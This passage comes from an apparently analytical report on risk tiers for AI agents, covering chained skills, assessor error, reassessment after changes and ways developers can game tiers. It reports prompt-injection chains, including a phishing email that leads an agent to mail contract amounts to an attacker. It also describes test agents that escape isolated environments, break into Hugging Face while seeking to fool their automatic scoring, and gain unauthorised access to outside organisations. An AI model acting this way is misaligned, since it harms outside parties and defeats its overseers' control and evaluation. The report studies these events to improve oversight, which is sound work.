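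They also give a rough formula for many paths. If *N* paths each carry an average risk *r*, then:

chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

If each of 1,000 paths has a 0.1% risk of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. This calculation treats the paths as independent, which they won't be, and Xie and colleagues offer the formula only as an approximation. Still, it shows why a firm might worry more about its hundredth connection than it would if it reviewed that connection alone.

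*ATAG* (2025), a method for mapping attacks on multi-agent systems, also multiplies risk scores along each path and sorts the paths by the result. This makes sense if each score is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, but scores measured on isolated parts can be badly misleading. Multiplying Xie's two single-skill results, 0% and 1.4%, gives zero, but the measured risk of the pair was 33.6%.

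A firm would also want to know how many false alarms a path search raises. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 13,598 skills that had passed a marketplace's security review. The search program connects two skills only if the agent can see the first skill's output and supply the second's input, the data types match, and the skills' own files support these conclusions. It found 612 dangerous chains, and 79.2% of the attempts to exploit these chains succeeded in laboratory attacks with three agent programs and three models.

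One of their demonstrations closely resembles the office manager's assistant. A user asked an agent with separate skills for reading and sending mail to check the mail and handle what was needed. The agent followed instructions in a phishing email and sent contract amounts to the attacker. The email named the sending skill, so this attacker knew more about the agent than most strangers would.

A commercial scanner that examines skills one at a time rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%). It flagged at least one skill in another 522 chains, so reviewing skills separately gives some warning. But this kind of review doesn't identify which combination is dangerous, and the warning is of little use if the scanner also flags many skills that never cause trouble.

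Matching labels alone, such as "reads private data" and "sends data", works much worse than the path search. Among 1,062 popular skills, label matching produced 829,462 links, and attacks succeeded in 16.5% of tests on a random sample of 500 links. The path search produced only 13 chains from the same skills, and with the same model, attacks succeeded on all 13 in at least one agent program.

However, the path search may miss many exploitable links. If 16.5% of the label-matched links are exploitable, there are about 137,000 of them, compared with the 13 that the search found. The search deliberately limits how many links it keeps, which may explain part of the difference. A tier based on such a search would contain mostly real dangers, but it could capture only a very small share of all the real dangers.

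### Passing a tier or a failure to connected agents

Tracing every path is laborious, so a firm might prefer a simpler rule such as inheritance, where every agent in a connected group gets the tier of the group's highest-tier member. This would draw attention to a low-tier agent that supplies data to a trading system. But inheritance can't raise a group above the highest tier its members already have. The records agent and the messaging agent are both in the middle tier under the weighted score, so the pair would stay there.

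Inheritance also crowds the top tier. The invented inventory in *Recursive Governance* has 17 agents, four of them in the top tier. Sixteen belong to one connected group, so inheritance would move 12 more into the top tier and leave out only an unconnected document indexer. The result is the same if tiers pass only downstream, because each of those 12 depends, directly or indirectly, on a top-tier agent.

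Narayanan and Nagaraj propagate failures, rather than tiers, from one agent to another. They draw an arrow from one agent to a second if the second uses the first's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails its behavioural test, their system blocks every agent downstream of it, however many steps away.

*Recursive Governance* simulates the failure of a top-tier agent that executes trades. The failure blocked six other agents, three in the middle tier and three in the bottom tier, while ten kept running, including the other three top-tier agents. The system also adds 15 points to an agent's score for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. This raised a report formatter's score from 4.8 to 29.8, above the top-tier cutoff of 28.5, but the formatter stayed in the bottom tier because the system keeps an agent's tier separate from whether it may currently run. The simulation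 provides no evidence about harm.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's blocking rule is a sensible way to stop agents from relying on a faulty one, but it starts only when a test fails, so it does nothing about the records agent and the messaging agent if both pass. They recognise that traditional risk management in banks has no provision for this kind of harm, which arises when agents interact after each has passed its own test. A prompt injection test might reveal the messaging agent's weakness, but they require that test only for top-tier agents, and this one is in the middle tier.

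Linking two agents would be a better trigger for review. The firm could then assign a tier to the new connection and test the agents together, using fake confidential records and realistic messages like those outsiders might send. If a fake record appeared in a reply, the firm would know that an attacker could use the connection to obtain confidential data.

### Harm that needs no attacker

A rule designed around prompt injection covers only part of the problem, because most of the ROGUE-AI incidents that caused harm in the wild had no attacker and hardly any were prompt injections.

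Test sets can also miss failures that happen without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 test cases for prompt injection. Every case begins with an attacker, and together they cover three of the registry's 12 categories of attack surface. The registry also contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still cause harm, for example by deleting the wrong database.

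Path-based scoring can cover some accidents if the assessor looks for more than leaks. Teaching slides from UT Austin, which build on OpenAI's account of prompt injection, pair an untrusted source with a dangerous action. They attribute the source to an "attacker—or accident" and give a stale file as one example. The DataTalks.Club deletion fits this pattern well because an outdated state file, which nobody had planted, reached a tool that could destroy live systems. A map of which inputs could trigger that tool might have exposed the danger.

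The broader search has a drawback: almost every agent has some unreliable input and some consequential action, so an assessor would also have to consider the size of the loss, as with irreversible actions. The search would also miss agents that overreach or ignore an explicit rule, because neither failure requires bad input. Those two causes account for 17 of the 72 ROGUE-AI incidents with real-world harm.

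A firm could rate each agent twice, once for the worst irreversible action it can take alone and once for the worst chain of connected actions it is part of, and assign the higher tier. Connecting the records agent to the messaging agent would then move both from the middle tier to the top. They could return to the middle tier if the firm removed the connection, or if the records system itself released only the contract of the customer who had written in.

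## How agents are misclassified without intent

Even a good rule puts an agent in the wrong tier if the assessor gives wrong answers. The more dangerous mistake is under-classification, which here means placing an agent below the tier that the scheme's own criteria call for. Some firms do this on purpose, but honest assessors also do it when they misread the criteria, lack information about the agent, rely on an assessment made before the agent changed, or never assess it at all. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to AI agents, so the available figures come from other AI systems and from related kinds of judgement.

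### Unclear criteria

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the AI Act's classification rules into an online questionnaire and tried it on 78 employees of one large industrial company. They watched 11 of the employees classify an AI system from their own work, and the other 67 used the questionnaire alone. Of those 67, 21 (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 named the question of whether existing EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessor to check it. Answering it requires knowing the scope and procedures of 20 pieces of legislation.

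Some of the misunderstandings were hard for people to notice. "Safety component" is a key term for the high-risk tier, but the AI Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery rules, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition can confidently give the wrong answer. Several participants also misread the questions about prohibited practices. They considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and so often misclassified it.

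The study did not measure accuracy, so the 31% isn't an error rate. Presumably some of the 21 reached the right tier in the end, and some of the other 46 got it wrong without realising.

*Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and much smaller test, did measure accuracy. It recruited 16 people who work with AI, seven of them with a legal background. Each classified four systems from their own reading of a draft of the Act, then four more with the help of a decision tree. On systems whose tier the draft made obvious, such as a spam filter, they were right 65.6% of the time without the tree (21 of 32 answers) and 71.9% with it (23 of 32). With so few answers, the true accuracy without the tree could be from about 48% to 80%.

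Hanif and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much people agreed with each other. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

| Systems | Alpha without the tree | Alpha with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Difficult | 0.23 | 0.09 |

People who used the tree agreed more on the easy systems and apparently less on the hard ones. A longer account of the experiment, *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (2024), suggests why. One of the "obvious" systems recognises patients' emotions, which made it high-risk under the draft. Nearly half of the people who classified it with the tree chose the limited-risk tier, because they didn't think it would significantly violate anyone's rights. The tree's first question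 is whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights, so people had to judge the danger before considering the facts. A question such as "Does it recognise emotions?" leaves less room for opinion.

More recent evidence shows the same split between easy and hard cases. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify two systems. All five classified a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk. For a medical imaging tool that also predicts body statistics from scans, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell. The experts had already seen a computer program's answer, which was high-risk both times, so they might have agreed less without it.

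Automated classifiers also make mistakes. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a classifier recognised 88% of the high-risk scenarios and missed the other 12%.

### Whether assessors would agree about agents

No published study appears to have had two assessors independently assign tiers to the same agents. Several studies have measured agreement on related questions, and on most of those questions people's ratings often differ by one step.

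In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers used a five-level scale to rate how much each of 20 people had delegated to an AI system. They chose the same level half the time and were never more than one level apart. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores were identical for 60% of the controls and within one level for 96.7%. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), experts rated how well AI could already automate various tasks and how much human involvement each task needed. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.54 and 0.51, respectively, even though the study added extra reviews to keep the ratings close together.

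People agree more about single actions than about whole agents. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), annotators judging whether an agent's action was safe agreed 88.9% of the time (alpha = 0.76). A whole agent is presumably harder to judge because the assessor has to imagine everything it might do.

Scoring one dimension a single step too low can change an agent's tier. Under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a single score of 3 puts an agent in the top tier. Suppose an assessor gives a 2 to one in five of the dimensions that deserve a 3. An agent that deserves only one 3 then has a 20% chance of missing the top tier. If it deserves three, and the errors are independent, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The rule is therefore much more likely to miss agents with one dangerous attribute, which its designers particularly wanted to catch, than agents that are dangerous in several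 ways.

### From an error rate to a number of agents

The number of agents that end up too low depends on how often assessors miss the ones that belong at the top:

agents placed too low = agents that belong in the top tier × share that assessors miss

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and 100 of them belong in the top tier under the scheme's criteria. Its assessors miss 12% of those 100, the same rate as the classifier in the benchmark, and wrongly put 5% of the other 900 in the top tier.

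| | Placed in the top tier | Placed lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belong in the top tier | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Belong lower | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

Twelve high-risk agents would run with controls meant for milder ones. If assessors missed a third of the agents that belong at the top, there would be 33. (A third is about the error rate in Hanif's test without the tree, though that rate counts mistakes in both directions.)

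The assessors in the table classify 94.3% of the 1,000 agents correctly. But someone who put every agent in a lower tier without looking would be right 90% of the time and miss all 100 agents that belong in a higher tier. A company should therefore measure the share of higher-tier agents it misses as well as its overall accuracy.

These mistakes would also distort any study of whether tiers track harm. Suppose agents that belong in the top tier have a 10% chance of causing harm in a year and the others have a 1% chance. After the mistakes in the table, the recorded rates would be about 7.0% in the top tier and 1.1% below it. A tenfold difference would look like a sixfold one, so the criteria would seem to predict harm less well than they do. Researchers could correct for this if they had experts carefully reassess a random sample of agents from each tier.

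A second assessor helps if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 12% independently and the company always uses the higher of their tiers, only one or two agents end up too low, though false alarms rise from 45 to about 88. But if eight of the 12 missed agents had incomplete descriptions and both assessors read the same descriptions, the second assessor can catch only the other four.

### Missing information

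Assessors usually start from a description of an agent's task. An office manager might accurately write that her AI assistant "schedules meetings and tidies files". But the assistant can also reach the accounting software through a connection that a technician added to her account years ago. She may not remember the connection, and an assessor who relies on her description will score a less powerful agent than the one the firm runs.

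Overlooking a single tool can put an agent in too low a tier. *Recursive Governance* includes an invented inventory with ten agents above the bottom tier. Under the paper's weighted formula, an agent loses two points if one tool that makes irreversible changes is overlooked. That would drop four of the ten by a tier, assuming each has such a tool. One of them, an agent that estimates the value of collateral, would fall from 15.8 to 13.8, below the middle tier's cutoff of 15.2.

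Documentation often omits facts that can affect a system's tier under the AI Act. The program that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested looks for 44 such facts. It found no value for 38 of them in the hiring tool's documentation and 39 in the imaging tool's. Many of the missing facts may not have mattered, but these tools were unusually well documented. The researchers had searched 128 software projects and selected ones whose files contained the facts that decide the tier.

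*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how much the evidence matters. In the study, language models rated how well developers had engineered 30 publicly available agents, rather than how risky the agents are. When the models judged the same evidence twice, 27 of the 30 agents got the same level, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. If human assessors behave similarly, a company would gain more from collecting better information than from a second opinion on the same evidence.

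Naik and colleagues' method reported the level as undetermined for 12 of the 30 agents because the models hadn't seen the files they needed. Agent tiering forms also need an "unknown" answer. Counting a blank as the lowest score makes an agent look safe when information is missing, while counting it as the highest fills the top tier with agents that nobody has looked into.

Safeguards that are documented but not demonstrated cause similar trouble. The two assessors who scored security controls disagreed mostly where a document described a control but nothing in the files showed it working. They gave the control the lower score in unclear cases. A firm could adopt the same rule and treat a safeguard as absent until someone has seen it work.

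An administrator can usually supply much of the missing information about authority in a few minutes by listing the account's permissions and connected services. Passwords in shared files are harder to find, so the assessor should also ask which folders the agent can search.

### Changes after the assessment

A correct tier can also become wrong later. Suppose the firm put the office manager's assistant in the correct tier in January. In March someone connects it to a payment service, in June the supplier replaces its language model, and in September the office manager starts using it to rank job applicants. These changes affect the assistant's tier differently under each of the three tiering rules.

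| Change | ARC | Weighted score | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Reassess, because the tools have changed | Adds tool points | No change of tier, because the purpose is the same |
| New language model | Reassess if it changes the agent's capabilities | No change unless someone revises the impact or autonomy score | No change of tier, because the purpose is the same |
| Ranking applicants | Reassess, because the context has changed | No change unless someone revises the impact or autonomy score | Can become high-risk |

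ARC has the broadest triggers for reassessment. It tells users to reassess an agent after changes in its capabilities, tools or deployment context, and also mentions new integrations and changes in data access. ARC acknowledges that a tier is a snapshot that may not capture gradual drift. Someone also has to notice the change and connect it with the form, which is easy when a payment service is added but much harder when people start using the agent differently.

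A new model is the easiest change to underestimate, because the agent's permissions stay the same. But tests by Xie and colleagues showed that the same pair of skills can be far more dangerous with one model than with another. Old logs can only partly replace new tests. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a changed agent can end up in situations that the old agent's logs never recorded.

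The effort should depend on the change:

- A new tool, credential or connection to another agent calls for a new assessment before anyone switches it on, since it can add an irreversible action or a way for private data to get out.
- A new model calls for a repeat of the agent's safety tests, and for a new assessment if the results differ.
- A new use calls for a check of the agent's purpose, the data involved and who could suffer from a mistake.
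- A change in the surroundings, such as a test database that becomes the live one, calls for a new assessment even though nobody has touched the agent.

A small edit to an agent's instructions probably doesn't justify a full assessment. The firm should still record each edit, because medical devices with more modifications had more recalls, even though most modifications were minor.

Reviewing every agent once a year is simpler but leaves many in the wrong tier:

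agents in an outdated tier = changes per year that should raise a tier × average time before someone notices

If a company has 60 such changes a year and finds them only at an annual review, the average wait is six months, so about 30 agents are in too low a tier at any moment. A weekly automatic comparison of each agent's permissions with its form would cut this to fewer than one if all the changes involved permissions. The comparison wouldn't reveal that the office manager had started ranking applicants, so the company would also need to look at what people ask their agents to do.

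### Agents in tests and research

A company may also leave a whole category of agents out of its risk tiers, usually because they aren't in ordinary use yet. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how dangerous such agents can be.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in environments it had tried to isolate from the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents escaped these environments and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

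METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

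Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation also left out OpenAI's own response and most of what happened before the attack. The counts are therefore approximate, but nobody disputes that the attack took place.

An assessor would easily have placed these agents in the top tier under ARC, because no one approved their steps or supervised them in real time. But a scheme that applies only once a company releases a product would never have required an assessment.

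OpenAI's controls had a similar gap. According to OpenAI's technical report, its research systems often lacked the safeguards that protect its products. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, and many research tasks shared one credential. In late June, staff had followed an alert to unexpected activity by agents in the same series of tests, but those on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. A top tier with a rule about when to halt an agent might have changed that decision.

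The setting seems to have greatly affected the risk. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product reduced agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own estimates after an embarrassing incident, so they deserve some caution. If the first is roughly right, a tier based on the finished product would be a very poor guide to the risk the same model poses in a test.

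Isolation is a control, like human approval, and it failed here, so running in an isolated environment isn't a good reason for a low tier either.

### Whether EU law covers such tests

The AI Act excludes some systems before its tiers apply, so the questionnaire by Schnitzer and colleagues has an "out of scope" result for military and scientific uses. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, with some arguing that its research exemption covers them.

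The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and OpenAI was running it to measure its abilities, which is research in the ordinary sense of the word. But the attack affected a company that had no part in the research. The exemption probably covers these tests if it depends on why a company runs an agent, but it doesn't if the effects have to stay inside the laboratory. The broader reading, based on purpose, would fit poorly with a law based on risk, because companies are most likely to switch off safeguards when they test for dangerous abilities.

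The European Commission has so far acted as though the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information after deciding the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The questions to Anthropic concern a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 6 December 2026, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

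Deciding that the Act applies to the agents wouldn't necessarily put them in a risk tier. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the duties for high-risk systems haven't begun.

Companies can put test agents on their own registers now, without waiting for lawyers. OpenAI plans to extend its monitoring to all work in which a model has access to tools and to add stronger safeguards for higher-risk research, which amounts to a simple tiering scheme for tests.

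Smaller firms have the same problem whenever they try out a product. Suppose the office manager tests a rival assistant for a week before deciding whether to buy it. Because it's only a trial, nobody fills in a form, but she signs the assistant in with her own account. For that week it can do everything the firm's assessed assistant can do, and nobody has checked what it can do with that account.

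## How tiers are gamed and what limits it

Some developers may deliberately get an agent into too low a tier to avoid the top tier's controls. They can redesign, redescribe or divide the agent so that its tier falls while its risk stays the same. Nobody appears to have documented this with AI agents. Evidence from related fields shows that firms often have the motive and opportunity for gaming, but rarely proves that they did it. The published rules for agents would still be easy to game, and most countermeasures either take time or put more agents in the top tier.

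### Gaming and other reasons for a low tier

Gaming is easiest to recognise by comparing an agent's tier and its risk before and after a change. Here are four things that could happen to the office manager's assistant:

| What happens | Tier | Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm takes away its power to send mail | Falls | Falls | Real reduction |
| The assessor overlooks its link to the accounting software | Too low | Unchanged | Honest error |
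| The firm uses it only to file job applications by date, and the provider claims an exemption written for such tasks | Falls | Low enough for the law to accept | Lawful exemption |
| The developer packages all its tools as one to lower its score | Falls | Unchanged | Gaming |

Gaming can be legal. The developer in the last row breaks no rule, because the scheme counts tools and there is now only one.

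Motives are harder to establish. A developer might package tools together because the result is easier to maintain, and the lower tier might be a side effect. A firm that wants its tiers to be right doesn't need to know the motive, since it would correct the tier either way. But without knowing motives, it can't tell how much gaming there is by counting the agents in the wrong tier. The direction of the mistakes is a weak clue. Gaming leads to tiers that are too low, while misread criteria lead to mistakes in both directions, but missing information also tends to make agents look safer than they are.

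### High-risk devices on the lighter route

Many high-risk medical devices did not go through the strictest review, but gaming doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Medical Devices* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined submissions to the FDA in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Firms sent 342 submissions for Class III devices, the highest-risk class, through the lighter 510(k) route, and the FDA cleared 228 of them. In the same years, it approved 170 original applications through the strict route. Leaving out changes to approved devices, about 57% of successful Class III submissions therefore took the lighter route.

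The law allowed this for types of Class III device that were on sale before 28 May 1976, when the modern device rules began, and for newer devices that were substantially equivalent to them. These devices could use the lighter route until the FDA either moved the type to a lower class or required full approval. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to work through the remaining types. By October 2008 it had reclassified only four of the 24 types that GAO found using the lighter route, and it gave no date for the other 20. According to GAO, the FDA finished in December 2019.

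The devices were openly in Class III throughout but didn't get the scrutiny that was supposed to come with it. Kramer and colleagues call these cases mischaracterizations and point out that GAO did not analyse why they occurred, but the slow transition seems enough to explain them. The episode is better evidence of delay than of deceit. It still mattered for patients, because these submissions were more likely than those in the lower classes to involve implants, life-sustaining devices or other significant risks.

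GAO's review of the FDA's files bears slightly more directly on gaming. Every cleared device had the same intended use as a device already on the market, and 86% had the same technological characteristics. Among 248 submissions that the FDA found not equivalent to an existing device, more than half had a new use or new characteristics. A firm therefore has a good reason to describe its device as similar to an older one, and it may choose an older one that is under recall. The files show what the FDA concluded about those descriptions, but not whether any firm exaggerated the similarity.

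The AI Act will have its own version of the 1976 gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, applies the high-risk rules to a system launched before they take effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A company could launch an agent that ranks job applicants in November 2027, a month before the rules for listed uses begin, and stay outside them for as long as nobody considers its updates significant. Agents change often, so a provider would have a reason to call every update minor, or to put off an update that would make the agent safer.

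### Employers who decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 divides hiring software into covered and uncovered tools rather than risk tiers, and employers largely decide for themselves which kind they have. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered tool have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the audit, and tell applicants about the tool.

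Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these documents as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with a published audit (4.6%) and 13 with a notice (3.3%). At least five employers must have published an audit without a notice, so even employers that had paid for an audit didn't always do everything the law requires of covered employers.

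It's tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers were evading the law, but the figures in *Null Compliance* can't establish that. The share of employers with a published audit depends on two unknowns:

share with an audit = share that the law covers × share of covered employers that comply

If the law covered a tenth of the 391 employers, nearly half of those covered complied. If it covered half, only about 9% did. Both figures assume that no uncovered employer published an audit voluntarily. Outsiders can't distinguish employers that game the law by arranging their hiring to fall outside it from those that use no such tool or simply ignore the law.

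Some employers may also have stopped using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes the law as covering employers that depend solely on AI to screen applicants. On that reading, an employer could leave the law's scope by dropping the software, which ends the risk the law targets, or by having a person glance at the results, which probably leaves most of that risk in place.

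Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book about hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless". She was not surprised by the low numbers, given how much discretion employers have. The penalties are also small, at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Ignoring any damage to its reputation, a firm gains from gaming or ignoring a rule when:

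cost avoided > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose an audit costs $10,000. A single $500 fine would not deter an employer even if the city caught every offender, though repeated fines could add up. If the city caught one offender in 20, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000.

Local Law 144 is good evidence that outsiders can't check compliance with a rule when organizations decide for themselves whether it applies to them and don't have to explain why it doesn't. If employers had to publish a one-line reason for being exempt, investigators could at least test that reason.

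### Firms that stay just below a threshold

Better evidence that firms respond to thresholds comes from French labour law, where many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and finds that unusually many have just under 50 employees, with a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. The labour rules are the likely cause, because little else about running a firm changes between the 49th and the 50th employee. The paper estimates that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

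The bulge doesn't show how much of the response is gaming, because it can include both firms that really stop hiring at 49 and firms that split in two on paper or leave people off their count without changing their workforce. To separate these responses, an investigator would need a second source on each firm's size that the firm has no reason to distort.

A company could check whether its own agents' scores bunch just below a cutoff in the same way. Under the weighted sum in *Recursive Governance*, the middle tier starts at 15.2. If 60 agents scored within a point of that cutoff, the company would expect roughly 30 on each side. Chance would put 45 or more below it less than once in 10,000 times. The company would still have to examine the agents, because the formula produces some scores more often than others, and some developers may have removed a dangerous tool to get under the cutoff,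 which the scheme should encourage. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the worst of twelve ratings, so its scores are too coarse to show this kind of bunching, and the closest equivalent would be unusually few 3s.

### The exemption in EU law

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems used for minor or preparatory tasks from the high-risk tier. The exemption applies to a system that has a listed use but poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The table gives examples based on the European Commission's draft guidelines.

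| Condition | Would probably qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for a decision |
| It improves the result of a finished human activity | Polishing a text that someone has already drafted | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
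| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Flagging inconsistencies in a teacher's past grading | Changing the grades without proper human review |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal rules that apply to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

Profiling, which rules out the exemption, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. The draft gives the example of a tool that checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy. The tool could meet the third condition, but it stays high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that systems for recruitment, credit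 assessment, migration and law enforcement usually profile people in some way. If so, providers of these systems usually won't be able to use the exemption.

A provider that uses the exemption as intended isn't gaming the tiers, even though an exempt system can still cause harm. The draft states that risk isn't assessed separately beyond the four conditions and that some risk may remain. For example, a tool that files visa documents has a narrow task, but an applicant could suffer badly if the tool misfiled a crucial letter. A provider would be gaming the tiers if it described a system as a filing tool while knowing that the order of the system's output worked as a ranking.

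The provider decides for itself whether a condition applies. Before launch, it must write down its reasoning, including why the system doesn't profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration, but the 2026 amendments kept it, along with the four conditions. They did shorten the registration form, so providers no longer have to summarize why their system is exempt or list the countries where it is available. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but journalists and researchers reading the database will see which condition a provider claims without its reasons.

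The version of Article 6 on the European Commission's website requires the Commission to delete a condition if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that deleting it is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Because the summaries are missing, outsiders will find that evidence harder to collect.

National authorities can check a provider's classification, order it to comply with the high-risk rules and fine it if it misclassified a system to get around them. The EU's AI Office has these powers instead for many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, which would include some of the best-known agents. It can also inspect premises and fine companies that give it misleading information. Osborne Clarke expects the market to impose some discipline too, because customers won't buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification. That seems plausible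 for a bank with a legal department, but an office manager choosing a mail assistant is unlikely to check.

Nobody can say yet how often providers will misuse the exemption, because the duties it would spare them haven't begun.

### Treating linked agents as one system

The draft guidelines' rule that linked agents can count as one high-risk system also guards against gaming. The European Commission says it wants to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk tier by splitting a system into parts that look harmless.

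Of the three agents that collect, summarise and rank job applications, the collecting agent might qualify for the exemption on its own, because it only files documents. It would lose the exemption once it supplied documents to the agent that ranks candidates. A component can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially affect the individual case. An agent that books interview rooms would probably pass that test.

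This rule is sensible because it is based on what the parts can do together, but it works only if someone knows that they are connected. If three companies each sell one of the agents and an employer links them, no seller sees the whole system. The employer may then, perhaps without realising it, take on a provider's duties because it has created a high-risk use. The rule also applies only where the combined purpose is on the Act's list, so it wouldn't affect a developer who splits a mail assistant to lower its score under a scheme like *Recursive Governance*.

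### Four routes open to agent developers

The developer of an agent could state its purpose too narrowly, add a human approver who approves everything, split the agent in two or bundle its tools. None of the four has a documented case in which someone used it to lower an agent's tier. The last three would all work on the office manager's assistant under *Recursive Governance*, assuming an impact score of 5 and, except in the last row, an autonomy score of 4:

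| Version of the assistant | Tool score | Risk score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with separate tools | 8.5 | 15.4 | Middle |
| One agent with all its tools bundled into one | 5 | 14.0 | Bottom |
| Split, first half: reads mail, reads and edits files | 3.5 | 13.4 | Bottom |
| Split, second half: reads the first half's output and sends mail | 5.5 | 14.2 | Bottom |
| One agent, with someone approving every action unread | 8.5 | 6.4 | Bottom |

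All of these versions can read the firm's files and mail them to a stranger.

A narrow purpose statement wouldn't change any of these scores, but it could keep the assistant out of the AI Act's high-risk tier. The provider might sell it for "sorting correspondence" while knowing that many customers use it to compare job applicants. To prevent this, the European Commission wants providers to state any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all their materials. Freshfields adds that a description won't protect the provider if it doesn't match what the system does in practice. But the amended Act gives providers another incentive to write exclusions. If a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system in that way.

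Someone has to check a purpose statement against how the assistant is actually used. If 2% of an assistant's sessions involved ranking applicants, a reviewer who read 150 randomly chosen sessions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would take time and intrude on privacy, since the reviewer would be reading other people's correspondence. The provider could instead block the excluded uses, but that would sometimes block legitimate requests too, such as one to file a CV.

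Lawmakers can also write criteria that don't depend on a system's stated purpose, as the AI Act now does for safety components. Under the 2026 amendments, a system used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Osborne Clarke gives the example of software that times lift doors. Its purpose may be efficiency, but it could injure someone if it malfunctioned, so it may still qualify as a safety component. The drawback is that someone has to work out the consequences of failure for each system, and more systems will end up in the top tier.

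Nominal human approval is probably the most tempting way to game a weighted score, because it lowers the assistant's total by 9 points and takes the developer almost no effort. Schemes differ on whether to count approval at all. One that does could require reviewers to pass the planted-request test described earlier. If a reviewer rejects all 29 planted bad requests, the firm can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 90% of bad requests, provided that real ones are about as easy to spot. At 30 seconds per request, the test takes each reviewer about 15 minutes, but writing convincing requests would take longer, and the firm would have to repeat the test from time to time. The firm could also record how long each approval takes, which is less work and would reveal approvals given too quickly for the reviewer to have read the material, such as two seconds for a ten-page contract.

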